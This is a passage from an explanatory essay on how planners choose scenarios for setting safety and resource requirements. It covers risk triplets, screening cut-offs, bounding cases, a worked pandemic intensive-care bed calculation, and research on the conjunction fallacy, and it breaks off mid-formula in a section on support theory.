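# Choosing scenarios for safety and resource requirements: added detail or probability ratings

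## What is a planning scenario, and how does it become a requirement?

A planning scenario is a described course of events that planners use to test a plan or work out how big it has to be. Armed forces use scenarios to decide how many ships or brigades to keep, hospitals to decide how many beds to hold ready, nuclear regulators to decide what a reactor must withstand, and AI developers to decide which safeguards a model needs. The result is a requirement, which is a specific level of protection, capability or stock that the plan must provide, such as "139 intensive care beds by the fourth week of an epidemic" rather than "enough beds".

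Planners can't provide for every possible event, so they have to choose which scenarios to plan for, and a convincing scenario may still describe something that will almost never occur. They can write the scenario in more detail, adding actors, steps, timing and conditions, in the hope of exposing the flaws in a far-fetched story. They can also rate it by giving it a probability, a frequency or a likelihood band, and then drop or discount whatever scores low. Planners can do either without the other, so even a ten-page scenario may have no probability attached.

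Official definitions of a scenario leave both choices open, since the three given here differ in how much detail they include and none mentions probability. In a collection by Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, the body that oversees the reliability of the North American power grid defines a scenario as a possible event, while the US standards institute NIST defines it as a step-by-step narrative that drives an exercise. The Department of Homeland Security's definition, which IADC Lexicon's *Scenario (risk)* reproduces, lies in between: a hypothetical situation made up of a hazard, something the hazard affects, and the surrounding conditions.

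### From war planning to business and government

*Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) traces scenario planning to the work of Herman Kahn and his colleagues in the 1950s at RAND, a research corporation that advised the US Air Force. Kahn wrote out different sequences of events that could lead to nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Earlier analysts at RAND had tried to assign probabilities to outcomes and find the best expected result, and *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (Farber and Lakhtakia, 2008) describes scenarios as a response to the limits of that approach. In the 1960s two corporate planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Shell, went to Kahn for advice. Both came to use "scenario" to mean a picture of a future state, regardless of the steps that led to it. Wilson's team assigned intuitive probabilities to its four scenarios,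 while Wack's team assigned none to its two. Wilson later adopted Wack's practice, which consultants spread through the business world. Government also adopted scenario planning, and by 2005 US homeland security authorities had a standard set of 15 scenarios. According to Ding's *Situation Awareness through Feature Recognition*, these were used to identify critical capabilities and provide a basis for decisions about resources.

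In the Hudson Institute text *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn argued that scenarios widen the range of possibilities an analyst considers and force the analyst to work through details that are easy to skip in abstract discussion. They also show how political, military and psychological factors interact, and they can stand in for case histories where real cases are few. When critics objected that only a paranoid mind could invent such plots, Kahn answered that the real world has plenty of them and that it is planners' job to worry about what can go wrong. To critics who called scenarios so remote from reality as to be misleading, he replied that a scenario is "not used as a predictive device", that nobody can be sure what is remote from a future not yet known, and that a bad scenario is a reason to criticise that scenario and not the method. He valued plausibility but warned planners not to consider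 only the most plausible cases, because events would continue to occur that observers find implausible even afterwards.

Saying that a scenario is not a prediction is a good defence when the scenario is used only to help people think, but a much weaker one when it sets a required number. A ministry that buys beds because of a scenario has put protection against such events ahead of everything else the money could have bought. Pointing out that nobody said the event would happen does not show that the purchase was sensible.

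### Scenarios, forecasts and plausibility

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or probably will, while a planning scenario has the form "if this happens, what would we need?" According to *The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues, 2019), forecasters extrapolate from the past, while scenario writers start from plausible assumptions about the future. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, *Modeling the critical care demand and antibiotics resources needed* combined the latest complication rates with a global epidemic model to predict how many intensive care beds and antibiotic courses the current wave would need. Events could prove that forecast wrong within months. Two years earlier, with no pandemic virus in circulation, *Pandemic Influenza and Hospital Resources* (Nap, Andriessen and colleagues, 2007) calculated what hospitals would need if 30% of the population fell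 ill. This estimate is conditional, so it would not be wrong if no such pandemic occurred.

Millett thinks people overdo the distinction between forecasts and scenarios, since every forecast rests on assumptions and every scenario reflects somebody's expectations. He has a point, because the same document can be a thought experiment in a seminar and almost a forecast in a budget submission.

Scenario writers usually claim that a scenario is plausible, meaning that it could happen, without giving a number for how likely it is. In *Scenarios*, a study of defence planning in the United States, Britain and South Korea, Neill, Hinkle and Morgan (2016) define a scenario as a fictitious but plausible sequence of events 3 to 20 years ahead. Claims about plausibility tend to become claims about probability. National Grid, the British energy network company, attached no probabilities to its scenarios,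 but one of its managers explained in 2014 that the company liked to think of each as equally plausible. Wheatcroft and colleagues observe that this comes close to saying that none is more likely than another, which is itself a probability rating.

A probability rating also needs something definite to apply to. Wheatcroft and colleagues give the example of an energy scenario that specifies an electricity price for every year. The real price will almost certainly not follow that path exactly, so the probability of the scenario as written is close to zero and is no use to a planner. A useful rating gives the probability of the event class, meaning all the possible events the scenario is meant to represent. If planners read an added condition literally, it narrows the class and cannot make it more probable, because two things together are never more probable than either one alone (the conjunction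 rule).

### The risk triplet

The standard way of putting scenarios and probabilities together comes from two engineers. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, hold that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The answer is a list of triplets,

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N,

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. They note that each sᵢ is really a category. "Pipe break" in a reactor covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. The categories must not overlap, or the same event would count twice. A committee of the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) adds a fourth question, over what period, and the addition matters: a steady 1% chance per year is nearly a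 10% chance per decade.

Kaplan and Garrick reject the common formula that risk is probability *times* consequence. A one-in-ten chance of 10 deaths and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths both multiply out to one expected death, but they require very different hospitals. Kaplan and Garrick instead keep the whole list of scenarios, sort it from least to most damage, and add up the probabilities starting from the worst, so that Pᵢ = pᵢ + pᵢ₊₁ + … + p_N is the probability of damage at least as great as xᵢ. Plotting Pᵢ against xᵢ gives a risk curve. A planner who will accept a 1% chance of running short can find the damage at which the curve falls to 1% and provide for that much.

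They use "probability" to mean a degree of belief and "frequency" to mean the result of repeated trials. If someone is as confident that an event will happen as they are of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less from a well-mixed basket of 1,000, their probability for that event is 0.632. On this view, people can use probabilities even when they lack data, though that doesn't make the numbers accurate.

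The list of possible scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so a critic may say that the dangerous scenario is the one nobody wrote down. Kaplan and Garrick concede the point and add a category for "other" scenarios, s_{N+1}, with its own probability, based partly on the evidence that nothing in that category has happened yet. This makes the list logically complete but helps less with requirements, because nobody can derive a number of pumps or beds from an event without a description. At most, the category supports a general reserve.

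### From scenario to beds

Planners work from a scenario to the tasks it creates, the capabilities those tasks require, the quantities needed and then the budget. American communities follow part of this process under a federal procedure. The State of Oklahoma's *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA)* lists its steps as identifying the threats, describing their impacts and setting capability targets from those impacts. The latest edition of the federal guide, FEMA's *CPG 201* (2020), standardises the wording of impacts and targets so that communities collect more specific, quantitative information.

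Nap and colleagues' study covers the three northern provinces of the Netherlands, with 1.7 million people. In its scenario, a new influenza strain makes about 30% of them, some 525,000 people, ill within nine weeks. Of these, 1,397 enter hospital and 578 die. Seventy per cent of the admissions, 977 people, arrive in a single week.

The tasks are to treat these patients, put some of them on ventilators, and keep other emergency care going. The capabilities are ordinary beds, intensive care beds with ventilators, and staff. The region has enough ordinary beds. Other acute care needs 30% of the 5,629, which leaves 3,940, and influenza patients would fill only 1,227 even if half the population fell ill and each patient stayed 15 days. Intensive care beds are the limiting resource. The hospitals could give influenza patients at most 136 of their 200 intensive care beds, and only about 90 at short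 notice. If a quarter of hospitalized influenza patients need intensive care and stay 8 days, the region is 3 beds short at the peak.

The weekly figures allow a rough check. With a stay of about a week, the number of patients in hospital at the peak is roughly the number admitted in the worst week minus the 420 who die that week, which leaves 557. A quarter of that is 139, which is 3 more than 136.

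Nap and colleagues end their calculation at the shortage of beds. A ministry would then multiply that shortage by the cost of a staffed and equipped bed, and compare the total with the cost of other ways to close the gap, such as stockpiling antiviral drugs, which the study assumes would halve admissions. Neill and colleagues consider such alternatives, with their costs attached, vital to the use of scenarios in defence. Public health officials have long had a free spreadsheet, FluSurge, that does the arithmetic of converting an assumed pandemic into the number of beds and ventilators needed. Even so, Meltzer and Patel (2017), in *Stockpiling Ventilators for Influenza Pandemics*, still call deciding how many ventilators to stockpile a major challenge.

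### Which details change the number

A planner can test any detail by changing it, keeping the rest fixed and recalculating the requirement. The first row of the table below shows Nap and colleagues' result, and the other rows extend the rough check to the upper ends of the ranges in their paper.

| Share of hospital patients needing intensive care | Length of stay | Beds needed at peak | Shortage against 136 |
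|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8 days | 139 | 3 |
| 25% | 15 days | about 197 | about 61 |
| 50% | 8 days | about 279 | about 143 |

Raising the intensive care share from 25% to 26% would increase the shortage from 3 beds to 9. The estimate of 3 beds is therefore far more exact than the evidence behind it, which Nap and colleagues describe as incomplete and sometimes inconsistent.

Many other details, such as the name of the strain, the market where it first infected someone, or the minister who gives the press conference, don't change the table unless they alter a rate or a date. In *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics*, Reed, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2013) trace the effects of influenza on a population to the severity of the illness and the number of people infected. Huang and colleagues (2017) used almost no narrative in *Stockpiling Ventilators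 for Influenza Pandemics*, a study of ventilator stocks in Texas. They estimated peak demand in a mild pandemic from 2009 data, then scaled that estimate up for moderate and severe pandemics.

Planners cannot always tell in advance which details matter. Wheatcroft and colleagues point out that people behave differently on weekdays and at weekends, so a model of a long power cut that starts on one may be unfit for the other. Neill and colleagues warn that in defence scenarios, a subtle change to the assumed warning time or the available bases can bias the result towards a favoured weapon. Sometimes planners find the detail that matters only by following the scenario through, which is how Kahn hoped scenarios would help. Nap and colleagues allowed for nurses catching influenza too, and found that their absence takes beds out of use just as patients arrive.

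### Detailed or sketchy, rated or unrated

Real scenarios exist in all four combinations.

| | Rated | Unrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Detailed** | Battelle's computer-generated business scenarios | American and British defence planning scenarios |
| **Sketchy** | The Dutch 30% influenza pandemic | The climate panel's emissions pathways |

Battelle, an American research institute, built its scenarios from as many as 24 factors, each with two to four possible outcomes by a target year. According to Millett, who worked on the system, experts gave every outcome a starting probability and judged how each would affect the others. A program then adjusted the probabilities and ranked the resulting combinations of outcomes by how often they came up.

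Defence scenarios can be just as detailed. Neill and colleagues list context, mission, assumptions, geography, weather, timeline and rules of engagement among the essential elements, but they do not list a probability.

The Dutch pandemic scenario consists of little more than an attack rate and a few other rates, but it has a crude probability rating, since the Dutch public health institute and the US Centers for Disease Control both called a 30% attack rate the most likely case. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defined four pathways by how much extra heat greenhouse gases would trap by 2100, from 2.6 to 8.5 watts per square metre, but gave none of them a probability. Wheatcroft and colleagues suggest this is because nobody can predict political behaviour over so long a period, and because the governments that read the scenarios can change which of them comes about.

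### Two ways a plan can fail

A plan can err by spending resources on very unlikely events or by leaving out an event that then happens. With a fixed budget, reducing one risk increases the other. The northern Dutch hospitals could prepare for the 50% intensive care share and find another 143 beds, but this would take money and nurses from elsewhere, perhaps from preparations for a flood or a different disease. If they prepare only for the 25% share, they are exposed to a pandemic worse than the most likely one.

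Outcomes are a poor guide to which mistake a planner has made. An event with a 1% chance each year has about a 90% chance of not happening in a given decade, so ten years of unused beds do not show that the beds were a waste. A disaster that nobody planned for also does not prove that the planners chose badly, since they may have had good reason to think it rarer than the events they did prepare for. Judging their choice requires knowing how likely that class of event was on the evidence they had at the time, and if they labelled a scenario only "plausible", there is no record of how likely they thought it was.

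## How do planners choose the set of scenarios and decide what to leave out?

Most plans use a handful of scenarios, partly because people can't keep many more in mind at once. In *Energy scenario choices*, Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues reviewed twelve scenario exercises for Britain's energy system, dating from 1978 to 2002, and found little explanation of how the writers had picked their scenarios. The choice matters because readers notice whatever varies between the scenarios and tend to overlook the assumptions they all share.

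Planners in other fields use more explicit rules. They plan for the worst case they find credible, drop events below a probability cut-off, pick one demanding case and assume it covers the rest, or sample a wide range of conditions. Each rule relies on an assumption about the events left out, and that assumption can be wrong.

### The worst credible case

Planning for the worst credible case takes a good deal of judgement, because planners must decide which cases are credible. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Design Basis Analysis* (2022), a guide for Britain's nuclear inspectors, says that assumptions about how long a worker stays near a radiation leak should allow for a blocked exit, an injury or some initial confusion, but need not reflect the absolute worst. British planners for civil emergencies set a similar limit with their "reasonable worst case".

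A worst case has no natural stopping point. Planners can always make a flood scenario worse by adding a power cut, and then a nurses' strike. Each addition raises the requirement and makes the scenario less likely, and without a probability estimate nobody can say when it has become too unlikely to plan for.

Planners can also overstate a risk by combining the worst outcome with the wrong rate. *Focusing on Worst Case Scenarios* (Hulin, 2014) gives the example of the railway hazard "vehicle moves into wrong direction". At worst, a full train runs a kilometre the wrong way and rams another train. Most wrong-way movements end far less badly, so pairing the collision with the rate of all wrong-way movements errs on the safe side. If trains on a network set off the wrong way 50 times a year and one in 1,000 of those movements ends in a collision, there is one collision every 20 years on average,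 but the pairing assumes 50 a year. Hulin recommends matching each outcome with the rate of the scenario that produces it. Overstating one risk can reduce safety elsewhere if the extra money spent on it comes out of protection against other hazards.

### Screening cut-offs

Planners can screen scenarios with a numerical cut-off instead of judging whether each one is credible. The Office for Nuclear Regulation lets operators leave plant faults out of the design basis if they start less often than about once in 100,000 years. For natural hazards the cut-off is once in 10,000 years, because the data can't support estimates for anything rarer. A flood expected once in 50,000 years is therefore outside the design basis, but a pump failure of the same frequency is inside it if its consequences are serious enough. Operators must still consider severe events rarer than the cut-off, but by other methods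 and to a less demanding standard.

The rule assumes that someone can estimate an event's frequency well enough to say whether it is above or below the threshold. There is little experience on which to base an estimate as low as one in 100,000 years. The regulator therefore says "about" and asks inspectors to check whether a small change in the estimate would greatly change the design.

A more basic problem is that the result of a probability cut-off depends on how finely planners divide events. Say the chance that a major port will close next year is 1%, and the planners drop any scenario below 0.5%. The closure stays in the plan if they treat it as one scenario. But suppose they split it by cause into ten scenarios (a storm, a sunken ship, a strike, a cyberattack and so on), each with a 0.1% chance. All ten fall below the cut-off, and the plan no longer provides for a closed port, although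 a closure is just as likely as before.

If a class of events has probability p and planners drop any scenario with a probability below c, splitting the class into n equally likely scenarios removes all of it whenever n is greater than p/c. Here p/c is 2, so three scenarios would have been enough. Writers can do this by accident, since every condition they add narrows the class of events unless they mark the condition as only an example.

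Operators may also have a reason to split faults deliberately. Inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expect a second, independent means of protection against serious faults that occur more than once in 1,000 years, so an operator could save money by presenting one frequent fault as several rare ones. The regulator tells operators not to subdivide similar events to evade requirements. Operators may group events that rely on the same safety measures, but they must then add up the frequencies and analyse the most challenging event in the group.

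This keeps the port from being left out, but it can bring back the railway error because it pairs the frequency of the whole group with the consequences of its worst member. Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve avoids both errors because it stays the same when a scenario is divided into parts that do the same damage.

Even with sensible groups, the scenarios that planners drop can have a high combined probability. If they drop 200 independent scenarios, each with a 0.4% chance, the probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. A cut-off applied to one scenario at a time does not account for this total, so planners need to check it separately.

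### Bounding cases

Using a bounding case saves work because planners analyse one demanding event and skip the milder ones, assuming that those need less of the same things. This assumption holds, for example, when a nuclear operator relies on a container being strong enough to survive a fall, because one analysis of the worst fall covers every way of dropping it. The same analysis helps little if the operator relies on never dropping the container, since preventing a crane fault and preventing a driver's mistake take different measures.

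A smaller event can also need equipment that a larger one does not. The Office for Nuclear Regulation gives the example of a broken pipe in a pressurised water reactor. A large break can lower the pressure in the cooling circuit enough for emergency water to enter without operator action. After a small break, the pressure may stay high until someone lowers it using equipment that the large break does not require. A plant built only for the large break might therefore have plenty of emergency water but be unable to get it into the circuit.

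Put formally, scenario A covers scenario B only if

rⱼ(A) ≥ rⱼ(B) for every resource j,

where rⱼ is the amount of resource j that a scenario requires. If the large break needs 10 units of water and no relief valve, and the small one needs 3 units and one valve, neither covers the other. Planners can then take the highest figure for each resource across all the scenarios, here 10 units and one valve. The regulator even allows operators to analyse physically impossible combinations of similar events for this purpose. The price is that the plan may provide for everything at once when no real event would need it.

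Hulin found the same problem in railway equipment. He rated three versions of the wrong-way movement by safety integrity level (SIL), a scale on which higher numbers mean more dependable protection is required.

| Scenario | Deaths | Can the victims save themselves? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full train runs 1 km the wrong way and rams another train | Many | No | SIL 3 |
| A parked vehicle jolts backwards and crushes a worker in a one-metre gap | One | No | SIL 2 |
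| A departing train rolls back onto a pedestrian crossing | Some | Usually | SIL 1 |

The worker's accident has a higher rating than the pedestrians', although it kills fewer people, because the worker can't get away and Hulin judges the accident more likely. He divides each rating among the safeguards that would all have to fail for the accident to happen, and their levels must add up to at least that rating. In the collision, the driver has a kilometre in which to notice the mistake and brake. The driver's chance to brake counts for two of the three levels, so the equipment that reads the direction switch needs only SIL 1. The parked vehicle crosses its one-metre gap before any driver could react, so the same equipment needs SIL 2, and a manufacturer who designed for the collision alone would build it to too low a standard.

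The ratings are Hulin's own judgements. He reports seeing this reversal in many projects but doesn't say how many. The logic holds regardless of the exact ratings, because a worst case can include a safeguard that a milder case lacks.

### Sampling for coverage

Planners can also spread their scenarios across the range of conditions instead of looking for a single governing case. Developers of self-driving cars work this way because nobody can list everything that might happen on a public road. Hawkins, in *Defining operating scenarios*, advises them to make scenarios as simple as they can without losing characteristics that affect safety, so that the set can cover the whole range. Developers first define the conditions in which the car will operate, then write scenarios across them, including predictable problems such as poor visibility or failing brakes. They can turn one scenario into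 many by varying a vehicle's speed or distance. Finally, they check the set against data from cars on the road to see whether drivers have met anything it leaves out.

Morphological analysis is a systematic way of laying out such a range. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, describe it as mapping every combination of factors and then cutting the map down by checking pairs for consistency. For a long power cut, it might go like this:

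1. List the factors that shape the event, such as cause, season, duration, area and warning time.
2. List the possible values of each. The causes might be a storm, an equipment failure, a cyberattack and a fuel shortage. Five factors with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations.
3. Compare the values two at a time and strike out pairs that can't go together. There are 160 pairs to check, and each one struck out removes 64 combinations. Ruling out a sudden equipment failure with weeks of warning, and a fuel shortage with no warning, leaves 896.
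4. Choose a few scenarios from what remains, for instance those that differ most from each other or those that expose weaknesses in the plan.

The consistency check can hide a judgement about probability. A fuel shortage without warning is unusual, but a sudden embargo could cause one, so ruling it out was probably a mistake. The check also doesn't measure how likely the remaining combinations are. The probabilities of all 1,024 add up to at most 100%, so no more than 200 can reach 0.5% each. A planner who applied that cut-off would have to drop at least 824, whatever the real risk of a power cut, so planners have to group combinations before screening them here too.

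A related mistake is to read a share of the sample as a probability. If a plan fails in 30 of 100 sampled scenarios, that doesn't mean it has a 30% chance of failing, because the sampler spread the scenarios over the conditions regardless of how often each condition occurs. The same applies to the much larger scenario spaces that RAND analysts have used for defence planning.

Coverage also depends on choosing the right factors, and the British energy scenarios did this badly. In 1995 the Department of Trade and Industry combined three rates of economic growth with two oil prices, and expected the six scenarios to cover the likely range. It used the same design in 2000. According to Trutnevyte and colleagues, the actual trend in energy demand fell outside the range. The department had varied the rate of economic growth but never considered a recession. None of the exercises from the 1980s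 and 1990s covered the privatisation of gas and electricity, and the twelve exercises barely mentioned the closure of heavy industry. Their writers mostly varied whatever people were worried about at the time: oil prices after the oil crises, nuclear power after the accident at Three Mile Island, and emissions once climate negotiations began.

More scenarios of the same kind would still have left out privatisation, because they would only have varied growth rates and oil prices more finely. Combining the work of different organisations helped more. Together, the seven exercises with complete figures covered the overall trend in demand, though often for the wrong reasons.

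Planners have reason to screen scenarios less strictly when they are testing assumptions than when they are setting a requirement. In 1982 a team at the University of Birmingham modelled a Britain without nuclear power. The country kept its reactors, but Trutnevyte and colleagues credit the scenario as the only one of its time to anticipate the growing role of natural gas. Other planners had assumed that gas was too valuable to burn in power stations. A probability cut-off might well have removed the Birmingham scenario, and planners would have lost the insight.

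### Starting broad and refining where needed

Planners who sample widely still have to decide how much to write about each scenario. For hazard analysis, Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, proposes starting with a few broad scenarios, looking for a solution to each, and adding detail only where none can be found. The broad scenarios come from a fixed scheme. For example, a controller that gives a dangerous command either received correct information and still acted wrongly, or received bad information.

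Thomas uses the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose computer could shut off the thrusters in mid-air. In the broad scenario, the computer wrongly receives a signal that the craft has landed. The detailed scenario adds that the legs vibrate as they unfold and set off the touchdown sensor. An engineer might address the broad scenario by having the computer check the altitude before it shuts off the thrusters. That would also protect against false signals with causes nobody had thought of, whereas a fix for the vibrating legs would protect against only that cause.

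This rule ties detail to a decision and needs no probabilities, so engineers can't use it to judge when a solution costs more than the risk justifies. Thomas reports that over eight years of trials, in fields from aviation to software, the method always found scenarios that earlier analyses had missed. But he developed the method himself and does not show how many of those scenarios mattered. He also acknowledges that it takes longer to learn and that nobody is sure whether it takes longer to use.

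### Automated generation

Computers can now write sets of scenarios. Language models produce fluent scenarios that often contradict themselves, while an older IBM system searches for chains of events and ranks them by likelihoods that experts supply. Polyscene, a program by Abdelwahed and colleagues, uses no probabilities. An analyst describes the starting situation, the actors, their goals, and what they can do under what conditions. The analyst also sets the maximum number of events in a story. The program then returns one story for each ending it can reach, provided that every actor has a reason to act and the events form a coherent sequence.

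In one trial, Abdelwahed and colleagues gave the program six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021, with a limit of five events. Six countries make 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations of war and peace. The program returned eight of these combinations, and five of the pairs were at war in at least one of them. Three of those five pairs (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States) had fought by the start of 2026. None of the ten pairs that were at peace in all eight combinations went to war.

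That result is good but less impressive than it looks, because the starting data already marked seven pairs as hostile or tense, including all three that later fought. Someone who picked five of those seven at random would have caught all three wars 29% of the time. The team also built the model after the wars, and they present the comparison as an illustration, not a test. The stories are less convincing than their endings. For example, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support on the way to war with Russia.

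A second trial, on shipping routes, is closer to setting a requirement because the question was how a disruption would affect a manufacturer's stock of parts. For the Suez Canal, the program found the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023. It missed what followed in January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo and others halted production in Europe for lack of parts. That was the most important outcome for a company deciding how many parts to keep.

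The program missed it because of the five-event limit. In the model, a factory stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, which already exceeds the limit. The limit is therefore a hidden cut-off, with the same weakness as a cut-off on probability. If the analyst had written the three late deliveries as one long delay and the two withdrawals as one, the factory could have stopped within the limit. The program also can't return anything the analyst left out, such as the rail link that the shipping company Maersk used when drought restricted the Panama Canal. Automation can search the combinations far more thoroughly than a workshop can, but people still choose the factors and decide what counts as one event.

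## Does adding detail keep unlikely scenarios out of a plan?

Psychologists have found that added detail often makes a story more convincing, even though each added condition makes it less likely to come true. A planner who distrusts numerical cut-offs therefore can't rely on detail alone to screen out far-fetched scenarios, though writing out every actor and step may expose some of their flaws.

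### The case for detail as a filter

The case rests on five premises:

1. A vague threat is hard to doubt. Nobody can refute "hackers might close the port", because it contains nothing that anyone could check.
2. Writing out the steps turns the threat into claims that people can check, such as "the cranes won't work without the office network".
3. If the scenario is far-fetched, at least one of those claims will be improbable.
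4. Planners will notice the improbable claim.
5. They will then drop the scenario or revise it.

Kahn argued that scenarios force analysts to work through details they would otherwise skip. In *Burdensome Details*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on reasoning and AI, describes a method of taking each detail separately and asking how anyone knows it. His example is a forecast of war with nanotechnology, in which China refuses to abide by an international control agreement and an arms race follows. Asking how the forecaster knows it will be China is likely to show that he doesn't.

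Vague threats are hard to doubt, and writing out the steps gives people something to check. But a far-fetched scenario may not contain an obviously weak step, and if it does, planners may miss it or respond poorly to it. For example, a writer who learns that the port's engineers are too well paid to take bribes can have the hackers steal a password instead and keep the ending. That is a fair correction if the objection was only to the bribery, but if it applies to every way of reaching the same result, the change just keeps a threat the writer favours.

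### How the probabilities multiply

The conjunction rule states that P(A and B) can never exceed P(A) or P(B). For a chain of steps, the exact probability is

P(S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ given S₁) × … × P(Sₙ given all the earlier steps).

If a story has five steps, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten such steps, the probability falls to about 11%. This is a problem for the case for detail, because a planner who checked each of the ten steps would find none that looked improbable, and so would approve the unlikely story.

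Each step's chance has to be judged given the earlier steps, or multiplying the chances can give the wrong answer. Suppose planners judge the five steps in isolation and give each an 80% chance. Multiplying gives the whole story a 33% chance. But if the steps always succeed or fail together, the story's chance is 80%. If no two steps ever fail together, the five 20% chances of failure add up to 100%, so the story can't happen.

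Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps, even correctly, gives only the probability of that story. Say hackers have decided to attack a port, and the plan describes one five-step route with a 33% chance of closing it. If they can also try a second route with the same odds, and the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.67², or about 55%. With a third such route it is about 70%. Adding a sixth and seventh step to the written route could make that story much less likely without making the port any safer. The risk that matters to the port is that hackers close it by any route, and the written story covers only one.

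A detail limits the probability of an event if every way the event could happen includes that detail. If hackers can close the port only by stopping its cranes, and they have a 10% chance of stopping the cranes by any means, then they have at most a 10% chance of closing the port. Finding a step like that is a good reason to give the threat less weight. Finding that one engineer would refuse a bribe is only a reason to change the story, since the hackers may have other ways to stop the cranes.

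### What happened when forecasters judged detailed stories

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow the conjunction rule when they judge probabilities. In their best-known problem, people read about Linda, who is 31, studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Of 142 students asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or both a bank teller and a feminist, 85% chose the second option. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be more probable. Tversky and Kahneman call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

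Expertise did little to prevent this mistake. In a version that hid the comparison in a list of eight statements, 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science made it. Practising physicians also made it with medical cases. They judged that a patient with a blood clot in the lung was more likely to have both shortness of breath, a typical symptom, and partial paralysis, an atypical one, than to have partial paralysis. Across five such problems, their average error rate was 91%.

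The experiment closest to planning took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. Both groups used the same nine-point scale, from "less than 0.01%" to "50% or more". Tversky and Kahneman don't report the size of each group. The forecasters also judged a pair of statements about oil, and 245 Canadian students had earlier judged a pair about floods.

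| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | The superpowers suspend relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland and the superpowers suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and US consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
| Students | A flood somewhere in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 3.1% |

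The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. In every row, the narrower event received the higher estimate.

The forecasters' estimates for the Polish scenario were 3.4 times as high as for the suspension alone, and that ratio understates the error. The two should be equal only if relations could break down in no other way. If half of all possible breakdowns involved an invasion of Poland, the Polish scenario would be half as likely as the suspension alone, and the estimate for it would be nearly seven times too high.

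The gap is small in absolute terms, about a third of a percentage point, or roughly one step on the forecasters' scale, from 0.1% to 0.5%. But a screening cut-off can turn it into a large difference. Planners who dropped every scenario rated below 0.3% would have kept a diplomatic crisis caused by an invasion of Poland and dropped a diplomatic crisis from any cause.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted himself, and the versions can be compared only between the groups. Planners, too, usually see one version of a scenario, with no shorter version to compare it with. Tversky and Kahneman consider showing each person one statement a more realistic test of everyday judgement than showing both at once.

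### Why an added cause convinces people

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it natural to ask how likely an effect is once its cause has happened. If the Soviet Union invaded Poland, a break in relations would be quite likely. The forecasters were supposed to combine that probability with the small chance of an invasion, but the high probability seems to have raised their estimates.

Motives work in the same way, which matters for any scenario with an enemy. In another experiment, students read about Mr P., a mild-mannered importer with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation. One group considered whether he had killed an employee, and another whether he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. Only 23% of the first group ranked the killing as more likely than his being a drug addict, but 50% of the second group did. The killing without a stated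 motive can't be less likely, because it also covers killing for revenge or in self-defence. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive has this effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself, and wouldn't immediately have occurred to the reader. They think the oil scenario gained less from its added cause because anyone who imagines a large fall in oil consumption will think of high prices anyway.

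A good scenario writer looks for that kind of motive. Explaining why an enemy would attack is meant to keep the scenario realistic, but it can therefore make the scenario seem more likely whether or not the explanation is true.

The same habit can make planners underrate failures that have many possible causes. People who judge by stories rate an outcome reached through a chain of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, as more likely than an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as a plan failing. A five-step attack is easier to picture than twenty different minor faults that could each shut a port, although the faults together may be more likely.

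### Detail as a list of possibilities

Detail can also mean listing several ways an event might happen, joined by "or" instead of "and", which psychologists call unpacking. Listing the possible causes of a port closure doesn't change its real probability, but it does change people's estimates.

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied how people judge probabilities when branches are missing from a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a system can fail. Their tree showed why a car might not start, with branches for causes such as the battery, fuel system and ignition, and a last branch for "all other problems". When the researchers removed some of the named branches, people should have moved the probability of those faults into "all other problems". Based on the answers of those who saw the full tree, that branch should have received about 47% of the failures, but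 people gave it only about 14%, leaving out most of the probability of the removed faults.

Memory helps to explain this, because a specific description makes it easier to think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to list seven-letter words in one minute. The students found an average of 6.4 words ending in "ing" but only 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter.

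Tversky and Derek Koehler later developed support theory, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s, the support, is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. If A can happen as A₁ or A₂, then

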